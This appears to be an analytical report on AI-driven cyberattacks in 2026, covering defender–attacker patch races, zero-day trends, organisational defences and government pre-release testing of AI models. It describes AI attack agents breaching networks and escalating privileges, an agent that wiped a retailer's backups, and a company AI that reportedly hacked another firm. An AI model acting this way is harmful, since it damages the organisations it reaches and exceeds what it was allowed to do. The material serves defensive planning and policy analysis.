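The maker of a program can search it for flaws before anyone else has a copy. If attackers later search the same program with a similar model, they find only the flaws the maker missed. The number left depends on how much the two searches overlap. Suppose a model could lead attackers to 100 flaws. If the maker has already repaired 90 of them, attackers have 10 left to use. If the maker found mostly different flaws and repaired only 30 of the 100, attackers have 70.

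The PHP case is a small piece of evidence that the overlap between different teams' findings is large. Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day, and Wiz also found the flaws independently. Attackers could presumably have found them too, which is worrying, but it also means that the repair removed flaws they could have used. Similar bugs had been known for years, though, so the three teams may have had the same reasons to look there. Their searches might overlap less in less familiar code.

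Defenders can also remove whole classes of flaw, which no attacker can undo. The PHP flaws were errors in handling a computer's memory, and some programming languages automatically prevent most such errors. Another method is formal verification, in which someone writes down mathematically what a program must do and then proves that it does. Few projects used to do this because it took so much expert labour. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had used it on more than 100 open-source libraries in October 2026 and found bugs that had survived "trillions of test runs". A verified program shouldn't have the flaws its proof excludes, but it can still have others, because the proof covers only the requirements that somebody thought to write down.

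Francis deSouza, who runs Google's security products, combines the two arguments in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026). He expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers use such models routinely, but sees a "critical window of risk" until then. Guo and colleagues also thought the balance could eventually tip towards defenders. So there is less disagreement about the direction than about how long the window will last. A bad enough attack during that window would matter more than a better balance afterwards.

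The optimistic argument also depends on demanding conditions. Developers have to repair old flaws faster than they add new ones, and someone has to pay for the repairs. The security consultant Jake Williams told WIRED that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit", which supports the idea that the supply of old flaws will run down. Yet two days after the PHP fix, the project announced a related flaw that affected fully patched versions. The repairs also have to reach the people who use the software, which is the hardest part for most old PHP installations.

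### What millions of attempts achieved

After three weeks, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed PHP2Shell break-ins, although reasoning from the patch window would have predicted a disaster. Attackers had a head start, tens of millions of installations may have been exposed, and they made millions of attempts. Card said the confirmed break-ins mainly involved Palo Alto firewalls whose owners had left the administration page open to the internet.

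There are several likely reasons. The attack was harder to carry out on a live server than in a demonstration, and many of the exploits in circulation didn't work. About nine hours before the public announcement, Cloudflare had put a filter in front of its customers' sites that protected them even if they hadn't patched. Other owners took their sites down.

The reported number of break-ins may also be too low. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added both flaws to its list of flaws under attack, and that attackers had run their own code on decoy servers set up to be easy targets. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told the magazine that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later. Even so, if the attacks had ruined thousands of companies, people would probably have noticed within three weeks.

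Two US senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, were more pessimistic. In a letter of 18 November, they cited PHP among their reasons for warning that defences "are not keeping pace", according to bdnews24 (2026). The disruption that defenders caused to protect themselves supports this warning better than the few known break-ins, which are weak evidence. Britain took 32 government services offline, and Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, took down the website that carried its own advice. If AI produces a scare like this every month, the precautions could cause a lot of disruption even when hardly any attack succeeds.

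### More attacks or better detection?

People who argue that attackers are pulling ahead most often cite Google's count of zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers flaws disclosed and attacked since January 2025, reports that attackers used 22 zero-days in August 2026, compared with monthly averages of 8 in 2025 and 11 in 2026. If the 2026 average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4, a modest rise on 2025, and August alone accounts for more than half of the increase.

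Something probably changed in August, though the change may not have lasted. If zero-days turned up independently at an average of 11 a month, chance alone would produce a month with 22 or more about once in 37 years. Such months should be more common than that, because one attack may link several new flaws and add all of them to the count.

The count also depends on attacks being noticed. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that its 2025 figures may change as past incidents come to light. Finding a flaw can itself add to the total, because defenders who know what an attack looks like can search their old records for it. After the PHP flaw was disclosed, Amazon searched the records of its decoy servers and reported an attempt from 17 October. It doesn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaw. Without Calif's discovery, the attempt might never have been recognized as an attack.

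The best way to tell whether detection has improved or attackers have become more active is to check when the attacks began. If detection has improved, many of the newly counted attacks should have begun months or years earlier, whereas if attackers have become more active, most should be recent. One Chrome flaw from the summer fits the second pattern. A researcher reported it to Google on 4 August, and at least four espionage groups were exploiting it by the end of the month, according to Martin (2026) in *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit*.

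That case also shows that the zero-day count is only a loose measure of what attackers can do. The fix was already in the open-source code on which Google builds Chrome, but Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* (2026) dates the update for users to 3 September, with the rollout taking days or weeks more. The attackers could therefore have worked from the fix, as they would with an n-day, although nobody has shown that they did. The flaw still counts as a zero-day because Chrome's users had no patch, and it counts only once, however many groups used it.

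N-days are better evidence that attacks have increased. Google recorded 141 flaws under attack in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, a rise from about 11 a month to 18. If those totals include zero-days, n-days rose from about 3 a month to 7. Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to n-days and think it's possible that AI has made patches easier to turn into exploits. The counts can't establish this, because they don't cover which tools the attackers used.

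Defenders' own discoveries have probably contributed. An AI research agent from the company Hacktron found the BeyondTrust flaw that attackers were using within four days. Of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered, half let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes this largely to where researchers point their tools, so it isn't evidence that AI naturally finds worse flaws, but defenders are still publishing more of the flaws that attackers want. Publishing them is still right if attackers would soon have found them anyway, but it does harm in the meantime if customers are slow to patch.

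### What early access can buy

Guo and colleagues recommended giving defenders access to new models before everyone else. Anthropic delayed the wide release of Mythos in April 2026 over worries about misuse, according to Fortune's summary of Google Threat Intelligence Group's May findings. The PHP investigation is one result of such arrangements. Calif carried it out under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet, using Claude Mythos and an OpenAI tool called Daybreak Red.

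This gave defenders a real advantage. Calif's report came 67 days before the first attempt that Amazon recorded. Without that early start, work on the fix might have begun when attacks were already under way. But the PHP project took 71 days to publish the fix, four days longer than the head start, even though much of the web depends on PHP and several large companies helped. A small project without such help would probably need longer.

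The advantage also shrinks sharply once the fix is public, because attackers can use it to locate the flaw. In the AgentCyberRange tests, detailed hints doubled GPT-5.5's score on web flaws, and a patch can serve as such a hint. An attacker whose model could never have found the flaw may be able to exploit it a day after the fix is released. Early access therefore helps mostly with finding and fixing flaws. Customers are still exposed for as long as before while they wait to install each patch, or for longer if a great many fixes arrive together.

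Each extra organisation that knows about a flaw in advance also raises the chance of a leak. If 50 organisations know and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. Akamai points out that the rules on keeping such information private aren't legally binding, and criticises companies for racing to be first with the news about PHP. AI developers added to the problem, as OpenAI, according to Sundararajan, announced on the day the details leaked that it had found critical flaws in PHP, which spread the news far beyond security specialists.

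The number of flaws found overstates how much an early-access programme helps defenders. A better measure is the share of users who have installed the fixes by the time attackers have a similar model.

### Cloud services, hospital scanners and water plants

A cloud provider is in the best position to gain from AI. It owns the code and runs the computers, so it can find a flaw, repair it and install the repair for every customer within hours. Google notes that cloud providers often do this without publishing a record of the flaw, which leaves attackers with no patch to study and no unpatched customers to look for. This speed also carries a risk, because a bad update reaches everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's did. Even perfect repairs to the provider's software don't protect a customer whose password has been stolen.

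A hospital that owns a scanner is in a much weaker position because it usually can't change the scanner's software itself. It has to wait for the manufacturer to write and test an update, and then for a time when no patient needs the machine. A water company may wait for a planned shutdown before it updates the computers that run its pumps. AI could speed up the writing and some of the testing, but it does little to shorten the wait for a time to install the update. If the manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting the model, the hospital never gets an update.

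Faster exploit development makes little difference to these places. Suppose water plants install updates during a yearly shutdown, and the shutdowns are spread evenly over the year. An attacker who needs 30 days to make an exploit finds 92% of the plants exposed, and one who needs a day finds almost 100%. Faster attackers hurt the fairly diligent owners in the table most. These owners patch half of their remaining systems every two weeks, and their exposure rises from 23% to 95%.

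Systems that are slow to be patched were protected because few attackers knew the equipment or thought it worth learning, and AI threatens that protection more than it threatens the patch window. O'Reilly pointed out that PHP runs the control pages of many network devices and other small machines, and he expects the unmaintained ones to be targets "for a long time". Defenders who publish a flaw in such a machine may help attackers for years, but if they keep it secret, the owners won't know that they need to put the machine out of attackers' reach.

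## Preparing an organisation for faster and more numerous attacks

A hospital can usually take a scanner off the internet in an afternoon, even though it can't write a software update for the machine. Many of the best preparations are also steps an organisation can take quickly by itself, and they work whether or not defenders patch flaws before attackers exploit them. How much an organisation should spend on them depends on what it expects to happen over the next 12 to 18 months, to about the middle of 2028.

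### What to plan for

Attackers are already using AI agents against ordinary organisations. The NCSC has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Attackers used agent frameworks to search internet-facing systems for weaknesses, and they breached some systems and knocked some services offline. The weaknesses were familiar, but the attackers worked faster and more persistently than before, and at low cost. The NCSC's latest yearly figures are a useful baseline because they stop just before this rise. According to ITPro, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant.

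Organisations also have to expect outages that no attacker caused. *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) reports that at least eight American systems failed between 12 and 17 November. One was a Microsoft failure caused partly by a software bug dating from July. Another halted flights after a flood of network traffic destabilised ageing equipment. In *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, a column for the news site Axios, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that most of the recent failures seem to have come from attempts to secure systems against future attacks. It isn't clear how well that fits the causes The Cipher Brief gives, but losing email for a day disrupts a firm whatever the cause.

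Several worse events are plausible. One is a far larger wave of familiar attacks. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, sees "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Another is a break-in at a supplier that, unlike the one at ConnectWise, seriously harms hundreds of customers at once. The NCSC also expects AI-powered malware to be used in a ransomware attack on important British infrastructure by 2028, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Cutting off a whole region's electricity would probably take a state, according to Inc. Russia's summary of an Axios column based on interviews. The Greek newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos, citing the same column, adds that the damage might stay regional because the United States has thousands of separate utilities and no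 single switch for the grid.

Present evidence doesn't support complacency, but nor does it support planning for agents that seize the whole internet or for an attack that disables a country's hospitals, banks and water companies simultaneously for weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, wrote that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". That fitted the campaigns they knew of, but the Zero Energy results have since made it doubtful for unmonitored networks.

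The Five Eyes agencies say that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months, as reported in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). If so, it is probably not enough for a board to review its plan once a year, and once a quarter seems about right.

### The forecasts and the people who make them

VandeHei and Allen spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and security, including AI enthusiasts and fierce critics of the technology. All expected cyberattacks over the next 18 months to be constant, increasingly sophisticated and highly disruptive. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because "highly disruptive" has no threshold and people in these jobs read many of the same reports. The best case they described was regular outages and small scares, such as a day without banking or flights. The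 columnists write that this assessment rests on private intelligence and an understanding of AI's capabilities, which outsiders can't check.

Axios reported a more specific forecast in October, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. Many people inside the AI companies expected a catastrophic AI event within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack that knocks out financial services, internet access, power or water. This forecast can be tested, because its window closes in October 2027. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company does not treat such scenarios as inevitable.

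The most quoted probability comes from Bridgewater, a hedge fund. *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (13 November 2026) says the firm is managing money on the basis of "a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". If the risk were the same every month, that would be about 3% a month and 46% over 18 months.

Bridgewater's reasons include a rough doubling of zero-day exploits since the first open models that were good at hacking, and how quickly attackers now exploit published patches. These are good reasons to expect more attacks, but they don't justify one in three or any other specific figure. "Economically destabilizing" could also mean anything from a bad week on the stock market to a banking crisis. The figure is best read as a working assumption. Bridgewater has a reason to err on the high side, because it argues that investors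 who wait for clear proof of damaging attacks will act too late.

Continuum Economics' *Cyberattacks and AI Misinformation* calls a major cyberattack a "tail risk" over 12 to 18 months, which normally means a chance of a few per cent. The note is undated but seems to predate the autumn's attacks, and the consultancy may mean a bigger attack than Bridgewater does.

Most of the forecasters gain something if people believe them. Horacio Rozanski, who told Axios that the recent outages were the "fog before the war", runs Booz Allen, which sells cyber defence. On 24 March his colleague Brad Medairy predicted another wave of attacks through zero-days (flaws with no available fix) within 30 to 60 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Autonomous Cyberattacks Have Arrived, Defense Executives Say* (2026). Google's count of zero-days jumped only in August, so he seems to have been early at best.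 Greg Jensen, Bridgewater's co-chief investment officer, was an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA*. But he suggests slowing the industry down and making developers liable for crimes their programs commit, which would presumably cost him money. The NCSC sells nothing, though its warnings may help it get funding.

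Sceptics can also be more credible when they argue against their own interests. Greg Notch, the technology chief of the security company Expel, called Amodei's warning about a swarm "far-fetched", although alarm is good for Expel's business.

An organisation can often decide how to prepare without settling which forecast is right. Suppose an attack would cost a firm $3 million, and $50,000 of preparation would halve that loss. If the chance of the attack is one in three, the preparation saves $500,000 on average. If the chance is one in twenty, it saves $75,000, which is still more than it costs. The forecasts matter mainly for expensive measures, such as a second data centre or a night shift of security staff.

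### The measures, in order of value

The most valuable measure is to list everything outsiders can reach from the internet and remove whatever doesn't need to be there. The FBI's alert on ARTEX and the NCSC's guidance of 24 November both recommend such a list, according to Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Once a service is off the internet, attackers can't reach it from there even with a zero-day, and its owner no longer has to react quickly. Suppose the dairy has 12 exposed systems, each with an independent 3% chance per year of letting an intruder in. The chance that at least one does so in a year is about 31%. Taking eight of them off the internet lowers the chance to about 11%.

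According to the NCSC, agent frameworks mostly find easy openings such as default or leaked passwords, configuration mistakes, and weaknesses in APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. For services that have to stay open, it recommends limiting the number of requests per account, adding challenges that stop automated visitors, and keeping information useful to an agent out of error messages. The FBI also advises organisations to search their own code for passwords and keys left there by mistake.

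Patching comes next, starting with the systems that are still exposed. These need fixes within hours or days, because attackers can now turn a published patch into an exploit about that fast. A speaker quoted in a CyberScoop article on the FBI's cyber strategy wants companies to "patch-all-of-the-time" instead of in monthly or quarterly rounds. A company can do this for its exposed systems only, since rushing patches onto every system would break things. If it gets 40 patches a month and five are for exposed systems, it can install those five within a day and test the other 35 as usual. If 5% of the rushed patches cause trouble, the company will have about one failure every four months, which is tolerable if staff can quickly restore the old version. When nobody can patch a system in time, it is usually better to disconnect it from the internet for a few days.

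The third measure is to use logins that can't be phished and to limit what each account can do. The NCSC promotes passkeys, which are cryptographic keys stored on a person's device. A passkey works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page captures nothing useful, whereas an employee can be tricked into typing a code from a text message into a fake page. Passkeys don't help if a caller can persuade the IT help desk to reset an account, and Bridgewater mentions a series of such telephone scams at major financial firms. To prevent this, the help desk should ring employees back on a number it already has. Limiting privileges matters because an attacker will eventually take over some account. Accounts used by programs need particular care, since they often have more access than any employee and unusual activity in them is easily missed.

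Separating networks limits how far an intruder can go. At the dairy, an attacker who takes over the payroll computers shouldn't be able to reach the pasteurisers. Separation also makes an emergency less disruptive, because staff can shut off one section and keep the others running. It ranks below the first three measures because it takes longer to set up and is easy to get wrong, as the misconfigured router in the Zero Energy test showed.

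Restricting suppliers' access comes fifth for most organisations, but first for one that has outsourced all its IT. The FBI warned that attackers use ARTEX to map which organisations trust each other and then enter through the weaker one. Each supplier should have its own account, limited to the systems that supplier maintains and disabled between jobs.

The NCSC's eight points, which mostly cover keeping agents out and spotting them, don't mention backups. Backups come late in this order because they don't prevent attacks, but if everything else fails, they determine whether an organisation loses days or months. At least one copy must be offline, so that an intruder with an administrator's password can't delete it. An agent in the card-theft campaign wiped a retailer's backups by accident, and a ransomware gang would do it on purpose. The speed of restoration matters too. A firm with 60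 servers that can restore four a day needs 15 days, so it should decide beforehand which four to restore first.

The last measure is to arrange outside help before an attack. Legal 500 warns that firms which investigate and repair break-ins may be short of staff when attacks surge. Suppose such a firm has ten teams and each case takes one team two weeks. If 30 clients call on the same day, ten get help immediately, ten wait two weeks and ten wait four. A contract that promises a quick response is worth less if the provider has made the same promise to 30 clients, so customers should ask how many it has. Insurers and lawyers may be just as busy. This measure is the least valuable, but it is easy enough to do in the first week.

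Each measure needs a test, because organisations often believe they have done something that they did only in part.

| Measure | Test | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer exposed systems | Every month, ask someone outside the network to list what they can reach | Their list has an item that the inventory lacks |
| Fast patching | Record the hours from each fix's release to its installation on the last exposed system | The average looks good, but a few systems take weeks |
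| Safer logins and fewer privileges | Give a tester a clerk's password and see how far they get | The password alone is enough to log in |
| Separate networks | Try to reach the plant or the scanners from an office computer | The connection works |
| Suppliers' access | In a rehearsal, cut off one supplier and time it | Nobody knows which accounts the supplier uses |
| Offline backups | Restore an important system onto an empty machine, with the main network disconnected | The restoration needs a password kept on the lost network |
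| Outside help | Ring the emergency number on a Sunday night | The person who answers has never heard of the client |

### What agents give away

Attacks by AI agents tend to be conspicuous. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 NCSC finding that models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. More recent reports from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the NCSC also give defenders signs to look for. According to PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond*, the attacks can leave "telltale bursts of activity".

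The bursts occur because each attempt takes an agent almost no effort, so it makes a great many. An administrator might log in to ten machines in a morning, so an account that tries forty in five minutes is probably under a program's control. Patterns repeat because a framework gives its agents much the same instructions, so they take the same steps in the same order on each machine. Agents also make odd errors, which may include trying passwords the model has invented, using commands meant for a different operating system, or repeating a failed step with small changes.

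Defenders can see these signs only if they keep detailed logs from many parts of the network, as the NCSC recommends. It also suggests tripwires, such as a fake password or file in a place where no legitimate user would go, so they give few false alarms. Tripwires can also waste an agent's time and money. Agents repeatedly set off such traps in the AgentCyberRange tests.

This advantage may shrink. Models are making fewer mistakes, and companies now run AI agents that also produce bursts of activity. An attacker who runs many intrusions at once can also tell the agents to work slowly and lose little by it. But an intruder who takes three days to avoid attention has given up the speed that makes agents hard to stop. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the FBI worries about that speed more than about stealth, because ARTEX's traffic may set off alerts but leaves defenders little time to coordinate.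 Rules that detect bursts will catch fewer of the slow intruders, but tripwires should remain more effective because they work at any speed.

### An intrusion at two in the morning

In a hypothetical attack on an engineering firm with 600 employees, an attacker's agent logs in at 02:00 with a payroll clerk's stolen password. At 02:20 the account tries to reach forty machines, which sets off an alert. At 04:50, just under three hours after logging in, the agent gets an administrator's privileges. That is in line with the faster cases in the FBI's alert.

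If the security team reads its alerts at 08:00, the attacker has had those privileges for more than three hours, long enough to copy about 570 gigabytes at 50 megabytes per second. The attacker may also have created new accounts and deleted any backups within reach. The team then has to assume that every password and server is compromised, which could mean weeks of work, because locking the clerk's account no longer fixes the problem.

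Now suppose the firm's software automatically disables the clerk's account and cuts off the computer where it is logged in as soon as the alert appears. The attacker loses access at 02:21, two and a half hours before they would have reached the administrator's account. Someone still has to check whether the attacker has another way in, but the damage is probably limited to what a payroll clerk can see.

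A person on call could also have stopped this attack. If she is at her computer by 02:40 and understands the alert by 03:10, she still has an hour and forty minutes to disable the account. But if she needs a director's permission and he doesn't read her message until 07:00, it is too late to stop the attack. Legal 500 recommends deciding in advance which emergency steps staff or software may take without asking.

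The fastest attackers would beat both arrangements. At the 15-minute pace that Google saw in one ARTEX attack, the agent in this example would have an administrator's account by 02:15, so it would no longer need the clerk's account when that is isolated at 02:21. To stop such an attack, the rule has to cover administrators too, and the first alert has to come within minutes, perhaps from a tripwire.

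Locking an account too hastily can also destroy evidence. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX* reports that the FBI advises victims to preserve their logs before revoking stolen credentials, but not to delay emergency containment. These instructions conflict at 02:21 unless the firm already copies its logs continuously to a separate place. Disabling a suspicious account instead of deleting it also helps.

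### What automatic isolation costs

The software will sometimes lock out innocent people. Suppose it wrongly isolates one account in 10,000 each day. A firm can measure its own rate by running the software for a few months in a mode that records which accounts it would have isolated, without isolating them.

The engineering firm has 600 staff accounts and 100 accounts that belong to programs. At the assumed rate, it would wrongly isolate about 22 staff accounts and between three and four program accounts a year. If each affected employee loses two hours of work at $60 an hour, the staff errors cost under $3,000 a year. If each program error stops the order system for two hours, at $10,000 an hour, those errors cost about $73,000 a year.

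If a serious intrusion would cost $2 million, automatically isolating staff accounts has to prevent only one about every 750 years to pay for itself, while isolating program accounts has to prevent one every 27 years. The firm should almost certainly isolate staff accounts automatically, but the decision is close for program accounts. Attackers favor program accounts because those accounts have useful access, so the firm can't ignore them. It could have the software wake someone when a program account behaves oddly, or block only actions the account has never taken before.

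Nearly all the isolations will be false alarms. Over ten years the firm would have more than 250 false alarms and perhaps one real intrusion. Unless managers know this in advance, they will probably switch the system off after it locks out senior staff a few times. An attacker could also trigger the rule on purpose to lock out hundreds of employees. It would be sensible to have the software stop and call a person after, say, ten isolations in an hour.

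The NCSC is cautious about automatic defence for similar reasons. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, thinks the main obstacle is organisational, because defenders can't risk breaking things the way attackers can. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the agency has published a framework for estimating how risky a defensive action is, so that organisations can start by automating the least risky actions, which often just advise a person. Chismon says more research is needed on how to prove that an action is low-risk, and warns that automated defence might struggle to keep up with attacks in the meantime.

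In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout favours faster defence but says that in medical and industrial systems "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself". A mistaken disconnection that would only inconvenience a payroll clerk could kill someone if it affected a ventilator's monitor.

### A small hospital, a mid-sized firm and a large bank

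A small hospital may have two or three IT staff and dozens of machines that it isn't allowed to modify. It can still block remote access to those machines from the internet, put them on a separate network, and limit automatic isolation to office accounts. It can't watch its alerts at night, so it should buy monitoring from a company that does, or share the cost with other hospitals. British hospitals can sign up for the NCSC's Early Warning service, which notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to August. The most important exercise is to run a ward on paper for a day, because the hospital may lose its computers through a supplier's failure as easily as through an attack.

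A mid-sized firm can carry out all seven measures and probably gains the most from them, since it controls most of its own systems. It may have put them off because it thought nobody would bother to attack it. Adam Marre of the security company Arctic Wolf says in KSL's *Expert* that "those days are gone". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim fits the evidence on how cheap attempts have become. In Britain, a reasonable first goal is Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, though the NCSC calls it a starting point. After that, the best use of the firm's money is probably to pay for someone who can act when an attack comes in the middle of the night.

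A large bank already has staff on duty at 02:20, and it can hunt for intruders, test its own software with leading models, and demand evidence from its suppliers, but its size makes defence difficult. With 100,000 accounts, the engineering firm's false-alarm rate would wrongly isolate ten accounts a day, and one of those isolations might stop payments to other banks. A bank therefore needs a much more accurate rule, or one that only restricts an account until a person has looked at it. It also has to learn which of its thousands of old systems could bring down the rest, which takes years.

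### What no organisation can do alone

None of the three can repair a supplier's software or tell from its own logs that a hundred others are under attack. Shared warnings help with the second problem. If 100 hospitals face the same campaign and one detects the agent with a tripwire, the other 99 can block it, provided the warning reaches them within hours.

Governments have begun to organise some of these preparations. An American executive order of June 2026 created Golden Eagle, a clearinghouse for information on vulnerabilities found with AI, according to Claims Journal's *AI Risks Require Tougher Cyber Defenses, Top US Officials Warn* (2026). Britain is spending £70 million on a centre to identify vulnerabilities across its infrastructure and economy, and £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national system of automated defence. The companies that signed the open letter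 in August proposed that AI developers give vetted defenders early access to their best models during major attacks, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Early access would immediately help a bank with skilled staff, but a small hospital would need someone to use the model on its behalf.

Much of this will come late for anyone planning for mid-2028. Cyber Shield is a five-year programme, and training enough people to rebuild hundreds of networks at once could take just as long. If a regional attack comes before then, a government will have to decide which victims to help first. Hospitals and water companies should ask now where they would rank.

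## Judging the case for government testing before release

A hospital can't find out what an unreleased AI model could do to its network, but the model's developer can, and so can a government body with early access. By December 2026 the United States had a voluntary system of pre-release testing, and members of Congress had proposed several compulsory ones. Testing could help organisations that can't defend themselves alone, but it also takes money and skilled people that a government could use to defend them directly.

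### The premises of the argument

The case for testing rests on five premises:

- Some new models let attackers do much more than they could with the models and tools they already have.
- Tests can detect this in the time available before release.
- A government knows or can do something relevant that the developer can't.
- A bad result can change the release or give defenders time to prepare.
- Other models won't supply the same capability soon afterwards.

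If each premise held for 80% of dangerous models, independently of the others, testing would help with about a third of those models. Testing could still be worthwhile if it is cheap. The case for making it compulsory also assumes that some developers would otherwise withhold dangerous models from testers or release them against advice.

### What already exists

CAISI, the US testing body, works mostly through agreements with developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It has since renegotiated those, and on 5 May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test the five developers' models before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary, and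 developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Meta, which said in August that its AI had hacked another company, was not among the five.

CAISI's name also changed, after a September order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the same role, with the center leading unclassified evaluations.

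The classified tests come under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he rejected a stronger draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Under the final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it doesn't authorise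 any compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The 30 days are the government's time with the model. The order doesn't set how long trusted partners must have it before everyone else, so a developer could comply fully while giving a partner such as a water company only a weekend's head start.

A White House official said that the agencies had finished the testing framework by its August deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Outsiders know who decides and how long the government may have a model, but not what the tests consist of or what result makes a model "covered". There are also no published criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

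The system is less voluntary than the order suggests. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate those customers from the rest, so it turned the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong", according to Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. After this, a developer may find a voluntary request hard to refuse. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, go further, arguing that a law requiring approval before release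 would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The administration has also added outside auditors. In late September, several AI companies signed voluntary commitments on internal evaluations, external audits and board oversight. A White House group called the Super Intelligence Force then had 120 days to recommend what the government should do, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. In early December, the group gave leading developers until the end of the month to hire their auditors.

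#### The dispute over British access

Britain's AISI has usually tested leading models before release too, but it depends on developers' cooperation. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all went on sale on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that the government had done the same with every new frontier model.

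Wanting to see the models first is understandable, but making AISI wait until after release means losing a second opinion beforehand. If two teams each miss one dangerous model in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. Real teams would share some blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. AISI also publishes much of what it finds, while the NSA's tests are classified. The dispute hasn't ended AISI's access entirely, since its Zero Energy results in December covered two of OpenAI's most capable models.

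The European Union can test models without an invitation from their developers. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request access to the most capable general-purpose models, evaluate them and, if necessary, restrict their availability, as Riegler and colleagues note.

### What Congress is considering

The bill closest to the argument above is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA each covered model before its first release and again before deploying a substantially changed version. The NSA would have 30 days to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the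 model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Three other proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest because it would require approval for every advanced model before release, while the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and that her Republican co-author has not yet accepted the changes. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, who had released an outline on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

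In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would let the government block a release and let the developer challenge the decision in court. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), they disagreed about who should run the tests. Ted Cruz, one of the three senators leading the talks, described the aim as preventing biological or nuclear catastrophes, so the bill might do little about cyberattacks.

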